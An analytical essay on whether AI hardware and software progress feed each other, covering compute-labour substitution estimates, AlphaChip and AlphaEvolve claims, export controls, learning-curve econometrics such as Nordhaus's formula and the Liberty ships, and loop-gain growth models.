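| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Researchers can replace compute fairly easily in the first model, but not at all in the second. The second model's main estimate of σ is −0.10, and although a negative σ is impossible in theory, this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second model is right, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up algorithmic progress, and a halt in hardware progress would badly hurt software progress.

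The data are not enough to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would not be affected if the true ratio were different but constant. They could be if it changed over time, especially in the second model, where the assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance. Wages also rose relative to compute prices over the decade while compute per employee grew, so the first model partly compares two trends, and Granger and Newbold showed that such comparisons can find relationships that aren't real. Whitfill and Wu consider their results qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements. They also point out that adding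 training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the first model were correct. This is evidence against the first model, but it doesn't establish the second.

The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment has to be. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs worldwide are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of high-end chips. If so, useful experiments grow with the largest models, much as the second model assumes.

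Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would separate the effects of two inputs that have grown together.

### Methods that were once too expensive

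Faster hardware can also lead people to adopt an idea that was published earlier. Evidence for this would be a delay between publication and adoption that ends when machines improve. Multi-query attention, the memory-saving method that Josephson's team tested, looks like an example. According to Josephson, researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem. Memory became a problem as models grew, and large models including PaLM and Falcon used the method. Hardware progress led to models so large that they needed multi-query attention, rather than making the method itself easier to run.

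Layer normalization, by contrast, already helped the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common, so hardware growth can't explain the adoption of every software improvement.

Josephson chose these examples with hindsight. A stronger test would list every method published in a given year, including those that failed, and check whether adoption rose as they became cheaper to use.

### Methods that suit the machines available

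Hardware can also affect which algorithms researchers look for. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain in training efficiency came from innovations that help more at large scale. Good algorithms may simply need scale. Or, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers may have found these algorithms because compute was growing and they expected to use them in ever larger runs.

To support this, they argue that we don't already know exactly which designs would work superbly on computers far bigger than any that exist because nobody has a reason to look for such designs, and nobody could check that they worked. By the same reasoning, a company with rapidly growing compute has little reason to perfect methods for small training runs. If its compute stopped growing, its researchers would have a reason to do so, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call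 this kind of response *directed technical change*. Because of it, algorithmic progress could continue if compute stopped growing, even though past progress depended heavily on scale.

If the argument is right, people who are short of compute should find more methods that work at small scale. Academic researchers have always been short of compute, yet the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied improved small training runs far less than large ones. This counts against the argument, but not decisively, because they studied components of modern large models. Their list would leave out a method that helped only small models and that the big companies therefore ignored.

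Josephson thinks DeepSeek-V3 owed much to methods that work best at scale. The model is another awkward case, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had adapted to meet US export rules. But its training run was small only compared with the largest American ones, so DeepSeek had not experienced anything like a freeze.

### Software that designs chips

The council stressed in its 2010 report how much chip makers depend on design software. It is less clear how much AI has added to the older programs. The best-known claim concerns *macro placement*, deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, should go. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) could, in under six hours, produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on every important measure. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

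Other researchers could not fully reproduce the result because Google had not released all of the code and data. One group of critics found that simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that help, did better than Google's method. Google's researchers replied that the critics had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, tested outdated chip technologies and possibly ended some training runs before the model had finished learning.

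Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reran the comparison to meet these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They started from Google's pre-trained model, doubled the length of training, used more computers and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. On the measure that AlphaChip is trained to improve, annealing scored best in six of nine combinations of design and technology, and versions of Google's method scored best in the other three. AlphaChip produced better signal timing than annealing in more than half of the cases, but human experts mostly beat it on the two larger designs. On one of these, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and a commercial placement program fewer than three.

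These results come from public test designs, so they don't show how well AlphaChip worked on Google's own chips, but they make it hard to credit the method with a general advance in chip design. Interest in the approach continues, but *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for learning too little from each trial and favours learning from human experts' layouts.

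The dispute concerns only one AI method. In the same tests, the commercial program's layouts used 4 to 29 per cent less wire than those of the human experts in all nine cases, although the human layouts had fewer timing problems in seven. Even the human layouts depended on software, since people positioned only the large blocks and commercial programs did much of the remaining work.

### Saving weeks and changing the rate

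Suppose chips double in performance every two years and a new design program cuts six weeks from the design of each chip. If chip factories still need two years to develop each new manufacturing process, the next chip arrives six weeks early and later ones keep the same lead. At any given date, performance is then about 4 per cent higher than it would have been without the program, but it grows no faster.

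If design is the stage that delays each new chip, the cycle shortens from 104 weeks to 98, and yearly growth rises from 41 per cent to about 44. Growth then stays steady at the new rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, each generation of chips would have to help save more time than the one before, or improve the next design by a larger factor. A comparison of layouts can't distinguish these cases. That would require release dates and performance data over several generations, along with a record of which stage caused the delays.

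### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a starting program and a way to score results. The language models propose changes, the system runs and scores the new programs, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes.

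*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes three uses of AlphaEvolve at Google. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It made a *kernel*, a small routine that runs constantly during the training of Google's Gemini models, 23 per cent faster on average. It also found redundant logic to remove from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Only the circuit improvement changes hardware design. The scheduling rule gets more work from existing hardware, and the kernel improvement speeds up software.

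Whitfill and Wu cite a 1 per cent reduction in Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve's discoveries. If all of it came from the faster kernel, that kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so no speedup of it could save more than that. AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini, so the saving completes a feedback loop, but a very weak one. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency triples each year, and at that rate a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of progress. The recovered computing resources equal about two days of growth in Google's stock of chips, if that stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate the world's does.

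One such saving gives a one-time head start, but a new 1 per cent saving every week would turn a threefold yearly gain into a fivefold one. We can't tell from the 2025 results whether AlphaEvolve could keep finding such savings.

Google reported these savings itself, and checking them would require access to its code and data centres. Later work has extended the method without testing the savings. The 2026 encryption project applies AlphaEvolve to other programs that run on TPUs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses OpenEvolve, an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve, on a problem in pure mathematics. It supports the idea that the general approach can work outside Google, but it doesn't show whether the 0.7 and 23 per cent figures are correct.

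### Revenue and investment

Cunningham and colleagues think a loop is obviously already at work in individual companies, in which better AI systems bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. If they are right, a company's system should improve first, then its revenue should rise, and then its hardware spending.

The actual sequence is different because investors pay in advance. OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion in 2024, less than the $5 billion it spent on compute for research and development alone. Epoch AI puts the projected figure for that spending in 2025 at $9 billion. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investment still funds most of their spending.

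Suppose investors see a promising system in 2024 and pay for new data centres in 2025 because they expect large profits from its successors in 2026. The 2024 system caused the spending, but the hardware appears before the revenue that was supposed to fund it. The record would look much the same if investors had become enthusiastic for an unrelated reason and the extra hardware had then produced the better systems. In both cases, a Granger test on yearly data would probably find that spending predicts revenue.

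Cunningham and colleagues would like to measure how a company's AI capabilities affect its cost of raising money. The most useful releases would be those that turned out much better or worse than investors expected, because investors could not have accounted for those results in earlier funding.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, covers the loop from investment to compute, automation, higher output and further investment. In its basic form, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest. An optional setting adds uncertainty and lets beliefs change as results arrive, which is closer to how investors behave. The model helps work out what effects the revenue link would have, but it assumes that the link exists.

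Revenue also pays for more chips before it leads to better ones, and it improves hardware performance only if some of the money reaches the companies that develop chips and manufacturing processes. Purchases cannot grow this quickly forever. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy.

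### Export limits as a natural experiment

Most of these links would be easier to measure with a *natural experiment*, an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome. An ideal one would suddenly cut the chips available to one group of AI researchers by a known amount and leave a similar group alone. If progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run, the affected group's algorithms should improve more slowly. If researchers respond to scarcity by redirecting their work, a larger share of that group's new methods should also save compute.

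The US export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, are the nearest real case. They are not ideal because the US government introduced them to slow Chinese AI progress, which is the outcome a study would measure. It is also uncertain how much the controls reduced that access. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese companies were still obtaining restricted chips, and that others trained leading models on permitted ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their supercomputers, although it describes the effect on its data as limited.

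Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a change in research after the controls. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to saving compute, such as model compression and efficient training, and compared China with the United States in each quarter. After October 2022, China's output of such research rose relative to the United States'. Directed research would predict this result, but Jin and colleagues present it as an association and do not claim to prove that the controls caused the change.

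Even the association is weaker than it looks, because the comparison uses numbers of papers instead of shares. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total doubles and its share stays at 10 per cent, its lead in efficiency papers rises from 0 to 100 without any change of emphasis. Chinese AI research did grow quickly in these years. The count also includes each author separately, so larger teams would raise it too. The data begin in 2022, so only two quarters before the baseline quarter can show whether China was already moving in this direction.

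Jin and colleagues also studied how often developers copied software projects related to language models in the weeks around four US policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. They inferred the country from the hour of the day, a crude guide. One of the four announcements was a law that mainly subsidized American chip-making. Copies also measure the use of existing software rather than the discovery of better algorithms.

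Evidence on hardware is similarly indirect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. The increases might be a response to losing access to foreign technology, but subsidies could have the same effect, and a patent count doesn't measure how good a chip is.

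A more informative study could take methods that Chinese and American laboratories published before and after October 2022 and train models with each method at several scales. If the export controls redirected research, the newer Chinese methods should compare best with the American ones in small training runs. If the controls mainly reduced the number of experiments, the Chinese methods should have fallen behind at every scale.

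## How a steady trend can look like feedback

The best-studied claim of technological feedback comes from factories. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran US aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane at a given plant falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Researchers have since found the same pattern for dozens of products, and call it Wright's law, an experience curve or a *learning curve*. As an equation,

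C = C₀ × Y^(−b)

*C* is the cost of one unit, *Y* is cumulative output (every unit made so far), *b* is the learning coefficient and *C₀* is a constant. Doubling *Y* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a *b* of 0.32 means each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, about what Wright saw in aircraft. Cost plotted against cumulative output is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

The usual explanation is *learning by doing*, meaning that workers and managers find better ways to make the product as they make it. But costs that fall for other reasons can produce the same straight line. If learning is the cause, it is half of a feedback loop. Production brings experience, which lowers the cost, and a lower price brings more sales and so more production. A government could then make a new technology cheap by buying a lot of it early.

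### Solar panels that nobody learns to make

The economist Matt Clancy gives an example in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, a post in his newsletter What's New Under the Sun. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the number installed. Clancy imagines an industry in which experience has no effect on costs, which instead fall by 20 per cent every two years because of, say, advances in basic science. Producers pass the savings on, and each 20 per cent price cut doubles demand.

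| Year | Price (1976 = 100) | Output over two years (MW) | Cumulative output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1984 | 41 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The price falls by 20 per cent every time cumulative output doubles, so these figures lie exactly on a learning curve. But the lower prices caused the higher output, not the other way round. Economists call this mistake about the direction of causation *reverse causality*.

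The mistake would be expensive for a government that relied on the curve. If it had bought an extra 12.4 MW in 1976, cumulative output would have risen at once from 0.4 to 12.8 MW. The learning curve predicts that these five doublings would cut the cost by 67 per cent, but in Clancy's industry the purchase would not have lowered it at all.

### Nordhaus's formula

Real industries probably have some learning and some progress from elsewhere. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what a learning curve measures in that case, and published a journal version in 2014. His model has four ingredients:

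- *b* is the true learning coefficient.
- *h* is outside progress, the rate at which costs would fall each year without any learning. It covers everything from research to economies of scale and inventions in other industries.
- *e* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.
- *z* is the rate at which demand would grow at a constant price, because of growth in population and income.

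Suppose that everything changes at a constant rate and that prices follow costs. If output has always grown at the rate *g*, cumulative output also grows at *g*. Let *p* be the rate at which the cost and the price fall. Then

p = h + b × g

g = e × p + z

The first equation is the effect of experience and outside progress on cost, and the second is the effect of price and other growth on demand. Each rate depends on the other, which is the feedback loop. Substituting one equation into the other gives

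p = (h + bz)/(1 − eb)

g = (eh + z)/(1 − eb)

A researcher who fits a learning curve measures how fast cost falls relative to cumulative output, which is *p* divided by *g*. The terms in 1 − eb cancel, so

measured coefficient = (h + bz)/(eh + z)

and subtracting the true *b* leaves the error:

measured coefficient − b = h(1 − eb)/(eh + z)

Nordhaus takes a typical industry in which outside progress is 1 per cent a year, demand grows by 4 per cent a year at a constant price, and the elasticity is 1. If there is no learning, the true coefficient *b* is 0 and the measured coefficient is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. Costs seem to fall by 13 per cent with every doubling of experience, although experience has no effect on them. If the true coefficient is 0.25, the measured one is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so a true saving of 16 per cent per doubling looks like 24 per cent.

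The measured coefficient is correct if there is no outside progress. If outside progress is positive, the coefficient is too high whenever *eb* is below 1. Nordhaus's 2009 text reverses this condition, placing the upward bias where *eb* is above 1, but his equations and worked examples are right. The product *eb* is also the strength of the loop, because 1 per cent more cumulative output lowers the price by *b* per cent, which raises demand by *eb* per cent. If *eb* reached 1, the model would have no steady growth rate. So whenever the model describes steady growth and outside progress is positive, the learning curve overstates learning.

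In Clancy's industry, *b* and *z* are both 0, so the formula reduces to 1/*e*. His elasticity is about 3.1, which gives a measured coefficient of 0.32. That coefficient measures only how strongly customers respond to price.

### Why adding a time trend rarely helps

If cost is allowed to depend on both cumulative output and the date, the date can account for outside progress, but only if output hasn't grown steadily. Under steady growth, cumulative output rises in step with the date, and a regression can't separate their effects, just as a Granger test can't separate two steadily growing technologies.

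Ups and downs in sales help less than one might hope, because a running total smooths them out. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives an example from purchases for the US Army Air Forces between January 1942 and January 1944. The monthly growth of production typically varied by 4.7 percentage points around its average, while the growth of cumulative production varied by about 0.6 percentage points.

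The two explanations also lead to similar forecasts. According to Clancy, an earlier study by Lafond and others fitted a learning curve and a steady yearly decline to part of the cost record for each of 51 products and technologies, then used both to predict the rest. The two did about equally well for most products, and their forecasts for solar panels to 2024 were nearly identical. As long as nobody changes how fast production grows, a learning curve can therefore forecast costs well without giving any evidence that learning occurred.

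Nordhaus tested how fragile the estimates are, using official US productivity data for private non-farm business from 1948 to 2007. With experience as the only explanatory variable, the learning coefficient was 0.278, well within the usual range. When he added a time trend, the coefficient rose to 2.149, which implies that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 77 per cent. Since productivity grew by about 1 per cent a year, all other factors combined would have had to reduce it by roughly 7 per cent a year. In a version for a 2011 workshop volume, Nordhaus adds that the errors in the simple learning equation had a year-to-year correlation of 0.89, a common warning sign of the spurious regressions that Granger and Newbold studied.

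He then repeated the exercise for 34 industries, comparing the price of each industry's output with average hourly earnings. Without a time trend, only 4 of the 34 learning coefficients fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The average was 2.1 and the highest 10.1. With a time trend, the new coefficients were almost uncorrelated with the first set, with a correlation of 0.009.

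The formula helps explain the very high coefficients. If an industry's output hardly grows while outside progress steadily lowers its costs, a large fall in cost accompanies a small rise in experience, and fitting the curve attributes the whole fall to that rise. The tests show that this kind of data can't measure learning, not that learning is small. Whole industries also differ greatly from the single plant and single model that Wright had in mind.

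Nordhaus was mainly worried about energy models that choose between technologies. If each unit made today lowers all future costs, its full cost is less than its production cost, so a model will favour whichever technology's costs seem to fall fastest as production grows. A modeller who assumes a learning coefficient of 0.2 when the true value is zero, and discounts future savings at 5 per cent a year, will understate the full cost of another unit by 51 per cent if output grows at 3 per cent a year, and by 39 per cent if it grows at 10 per cent.

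### The Liberty ships

Sometimes the outside progress is something specific that researchers could have measured. During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards built 2,580 cargo ships to a single design, the Liberty ship. Output per worker rose by about 40 per cent a year for three years. Allen Searle found in 1945 that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output had cut labour hours per ship by 12 to 24 per cent. In 1965 Leonard Rapping estimated that each doubling raised output by 11 to 34 per cent when labour and the number of building berths were held constant. Adding a time trend made little difference to his estimate. The economist Robert Lucas later praised "the cleanness of the experiment", because the yards had apparently built the same ship with the same equipment.

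Peter Thompson went to the National Archives to check for a 1997 draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* He concentrated on the California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, in Los Angeles. Its first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days to build, and its last took about 475,000 hours and 48 days.

The equipment had changed. Rapping had measured capital by the number of berths, which hardly changed at any one yard. But only about a third of the money Calship eventually received was for building its berths and their supporting facilities. Most of the rest came after it had started producing ships, and paid for larger cranes, welding equipment and buildings where workers assembled large sections before lifting them onto the hull.

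These investments tracked cumulative output more closely than they tracked time. On a logarithmic scale, Calship's approved capital spending had a correlation of 0.91 with its cumulative output but only 0.72 with the date. This could explain why Rapping did not detect the problem by including a time trend, which removes the effect of an omitted cause, such as capital spending, only if that cause changes steadily over time. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to the Calship data, the coefficient on cumulative output was 0.30. When he replaced cumulative output with capital, the coefficient on capital was 0.34.

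The quality of the ships also fell. In January 1943 a tanker called the *Schenectady* broke in two at its dock in calm water, a day after completion. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 63 eventually developed fractures. Bonuses for fast work had encouraged some welders to fill joints with loose metal and weld over the top. Thompson estimated that, for ships begun before design changes in May 1943, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the chance of a fracture from almost nothing to about a third. Even so, he calculated that the cost of the fractures was equivalent to at most 3 per cent of the labour the first ships had needed. Lower quality therefore accounted for little of the productivity gain.

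In the 1997 draft, Thompson divided the gain among its possible causes and found that an average of about 5 per cent was unexplained. He concluded that this left "no room for learning by doing". That conclusion goes further than his method allows, because he attributed all the improvement over the first twenty ships to the unfinished state of the yard. The yard surely was a handicap. But experience doubled more than four times between the first ship and the twentieth, about half of all the doublings in Calship's Liberty production, so much of any learning should have happened then.

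His estimate for the later ships has a similar problem. Because his capital figures contained errors, Thompson estimated capital's effect from the part of capital he could predict from the date and cumulative output. If experience also reduced labour hours directly, this procedure would attribute that reduction to capital. The estimates imply that doubling both capital and labour would nearly quadruple a yard's output, which may mean that they attribute the effect of something else to capital, although Rapping's estimates had a similar implication.

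Learning may also have led to some of the investment, if building ships showed managers which equipment they lacked. Thompson replies that the main investments were responses to new government orders. For example, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, the same day officials approved $2.8 million for new facilities. The orders explain why the yard got more money, but experience may still have influenced what it bought. A senior official told Congress that requests for equipment often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted".

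Thompson's published 2001 article, which has the same title, makes the more modest claims that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that the yards achieved part of the measured productivity gain by sacrificing quality. These findings show that the Liberty ships were not a clean experiment, but they leave open how much the shipbuilders learned.

### Wartime orders as a natural experiment

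Falling prices did not cause the armed forces to buy more weapons during the war, which is a great advantage for studying learning. Lafond and colleagues therefore use the war as a natural experiment. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs determined most orders. A government review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940, officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

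When orders don't depend on price, there is no reverse causality, but an omitted trend still affects the estimate. With *e* at 0, Nordhaus's measured coefficient becomes *b* + *h*/*z*. In his example without learning, it would be 0.25, higher than before. To separate experience from time, researchers also need production to grow unevenly, as it did during the war. Ford's output of one armoured car reached about 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, roughly in line with the total number built.

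Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets, partly from Ford's archives and from a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. For each, they estimated the learning coefficient with and without a time trend. They then calculated how much of the average fall in cost the time trend explained. The last column gives the remainder.

| Cost measure | Coverage | Coefficient without time trend | Coefficient with time trend | Share credited to experience |
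|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 monthly series, mostly aircraft | 0.253 | 0.217 | 67% |
| Total cost per unit | 523 products, each at two dates | 0.098 | 0.055 | 40% |
| Contract prices | 10 monthly indices for the War Department and its branches | 0.189 | 0.106 | 46% |

Leaving out the time trend raised the learning coefficient by about a sixth in the first set of data and by nearly four fifths in the other two. Nordhaus predicted this bias, but the learning effect did not disappear when the trend was included. Lafond and colleagues also fitted separate curves to 118 of the labour series. Most of these had a similar learning coefficient with and without the time trend, unlike Nordhaus's industries.

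The 67 per cent is probably the least reliable measure of learning. Labour hours fall when a factory gets more machinery, so Thompson's objection applies to these data. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that growth in capital may explain why labour hours fell so much faster than total costs. The 46 per cent is uncertain because the contract data yielded only seven usable series and the coefficient of 0.106 is not statistically significant. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each series its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate.

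The 40 and 46 per cent figures depend on guesses about how many similar products each industry had made before the war, while the 67 per cent figure does not account for earlier production. Other plausible assumptions often give experience a smaller share, but not less than about 30 per cent. Lafond and colleagues also concede that orders were not completely independent of cost. An efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders, and the armed forces may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft.

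They conclude overall, including in the version published in 2022, that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. "Experience" here means anything that grew with a product's own output, including research that the output led to. The estimates come mainly from mass production of fixed designs, so they may not apply to products that manufacturers keep redesigning.

### Learning in a car factory

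Direct observation inside a factory avoids some of these difficulties. Clancy describes a study in which Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed a car assembly plant through its first year after a major redesign. Defects per car fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and they formed a straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic axes. The plant made no major changes to its production technology during the year, so new machinery can't explain the improvement.

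The researchers could also see what the plant had learned. Two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly because one moulded piece varied in shape, and a small change to the plastic solved the problem. Another part was sometimes loose, so managers changed the assembly procedure and had other workers check the bolt. A second shift started mid-year, and after a week of training its defect rate on its first full day matched the experienced shift's, so most of the knowledge was evidently in the plant's procedures.

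The repairs are better evidence than a regression alone, because workers discovered the faults by building cars. Lafond and colleagues note that in the plant's weekly data, experience and time had effects in opposite directions, a typical symptom when two variables are hard to separate. The problem disappeared with the larger set of daily data. The repairs show that the link from production to improvement is real, but we can't infer from one plant's first year how much of an industry's long-run progress comes from it.

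### Crediting the loop or the trend

In all these cases, an analyst may leave out a cause that has grown alongside the feedback and attribute that cause's effect to the feedback. The error is larger when the omitted cause is stronger and when it has more closely followed the variable in the loop. With hardware and software, the same mistake would be to attribute the effect of a common cause, such as growing demand for computing, to a link between the two.

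Researchers can also credit too little to the loop if they omit a trend that works against learning. In Nordhaus's example with a true coefficient of 0.25, suppose that rising material prices add 1 per cent a year to costs, so that *h* is −0.01 instead of 0.01. The measured coefficient is then (−0.01 + 0.01)/(−0.01 + 0.04) = 0. Learning exactly offsets the rising prices, so costs stay constant and an analyst concludes that there is no learning. Improvements in quality can have the same effect. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Indian firms in which unit costs tended to rise with experience in sectors that did a lot of research, possibly because the products were getting better.

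Including a time trend in a regression can also hide learning. If experience is badly measured and has grown steadily, the date may track true experience better than the researcher's figures do, and the regression will attribute the effect of experience to the date. In one study that Lafond and colleagues review, adding a trend to data on renewable energy in several countries greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. The estimate without the trend could have been too high, or the estimate with it too low.

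The trend may also include learning that spread from elsewhere. If a plant improves by copying methods that other plants discovered through production, the improvement comes from the industry's output rather than its own. In a study of a single plant, this would look like outside progress, although it is feedback for the industry as a whole. Lafond and colleagues looked for this effect by adding total war production to their equations, but the results were inconsistent and rarely significant.

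Finally, researchers can remove part of a loop by controlling for one of its steps. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen studied more than a thousand products at a large chemical company. According to Thompson, they found that differences in learning rates came largely from differences in research on production methods. But the company tended to direct that research to products with high cumulative output, because it expected to keep making a lot of them and so gain more from a cheaper process. We should hold the research constant if we want to know whether workers improve with practice, but not if we want to know whether making more of a product eventually lowers its cost. Production attracted some of the research, so holding it constant would make the loop look weaker than it is.

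## When a feedback loop speeds progress up

In Nordhaus's learning model, steady growth is possible only if *eb*, the strength of the feedback loop, is below 1. A similar number measures the strength of the feedback loop in research, and that loop can be quite strong without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

### How past discoveries affect the next ones

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which progress depends on how much research people are doing and on how much they have already discovered. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If *A* is the level of a technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and *R* is research effort, then

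yearly addition to *A* = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing by *A* gives the growth equation from Erdil's model of a shared budget. In that equation, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as *A* rises.

The exponent 1 − β is an elasticity. When *A* is 1 per cent higher, the same research effort adds 1 − β per cent more to it each year. To keep the growth rate constant, it would have to add 1 per cent more, because *A* itself is 1 per cent larger. Growth therefore speeds up if the elasticity is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table below shows what happens if research effort never changes and growth starts at 40 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

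| Elasticity of progress to *A* | Time for *A* to grow 10-fold | Time for *A* to grow 100-fold | Growth rate at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 years | 45 years | 4% a year |
| 1 | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 40% a year |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 4.5 years | 400% a year |

With an elasticity of 0.5, past discoveries help, since researchers add ten times as much per year once *A* has grown 100-fold. But *A* has grown faster than the yearly additions, so its growth rate has fallen. With an elasticity of 1.5, the equation makes *A* infinite after five years. No real technology can do that, so the elasticity would eventually have to fall, but *A* could grow a great deal before then.

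### Computers that help to design computers

Chips are a good test of whether a feedback loop speeds progress up, because engineers have used each generation of computers to design the next. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, so growth did not accelerate despite the feedback loop and the extra effort.

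We can use these figures to estimate the elasticity. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.7 per cent a year. If growth stayed constant, the extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so β = λ × 6.7/35. With λ at 1, β is 0.19 and the elasticity is 0.81. On the same assumption, if chip makers had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, growth would have been only about 2 per cent a year by the time chips reached the density of 2014.

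This elasticity combines two opposing effects. Better computers made chip designers more productive, but each further doubling was harder to achieve. The data show that the second effect was larger, but not how much computers helped. The estimate also depends on λ. If research teams duplicate each other's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles progress, the elasticity is closer to 1, though it would reach 1 only if the extra effort had achieved nothing.

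### Adding a loop through AI

In Jones's model only people do research. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help to find better algorithms. The strength of a loop with several links is the product of the links' elasticities. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.1 per cent, the efficiency gain raises research effort by 0.2 per cent. When there are several loops, their strengths add up.

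Let *v* be the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency and *u* the elasticity of research effort to capability. The total elasticity of progress to *A* is then

(1 − β) + λ × u × v

and growth accelerates by itself if this exceeds 1. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives an equivalent condition:

(λ/β) × u × v > 1

The left-hand side is the *loop gain*, which is how much of a proportional increase returns after one trip round the loop. Suppose research effort rises permanently by 1 per cent. Algorithms improve faster until the growing difficulty of finding improvements cancels the extra effort, and they end up λ/β per cent better than they would have been. Economists call λ/β the *return to research*. The better algorithms raise capability, which raises research effort again, by λ/β × *u* × *v* per cent. Each trip round the loop adds less than the last if this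 second rise is below 1 per cent, and more if it is above.

### How much a weaker loop adds

A loop gain below 1 doesn't mean that the loop has no effect. Suppose a technology would grow at the rate *g₀* without the loop, and call the loop gain *L*. The first trip adds *L* × *g₀*, the second adds *L*² × *g₀*, and so on. The sum is

growth = g₀/(1 − L)

The loop doubles the growth rate when *L* is 0.5 and raises it tenfold when *L* is 0.9. In both cases, the growth rate settles at its new level if outside inputs keep growing as before. The loop then accounts for a share *L* of growth, because removing it would reduce the rate from *g₀*/(1 − *L*) to *g₀*.

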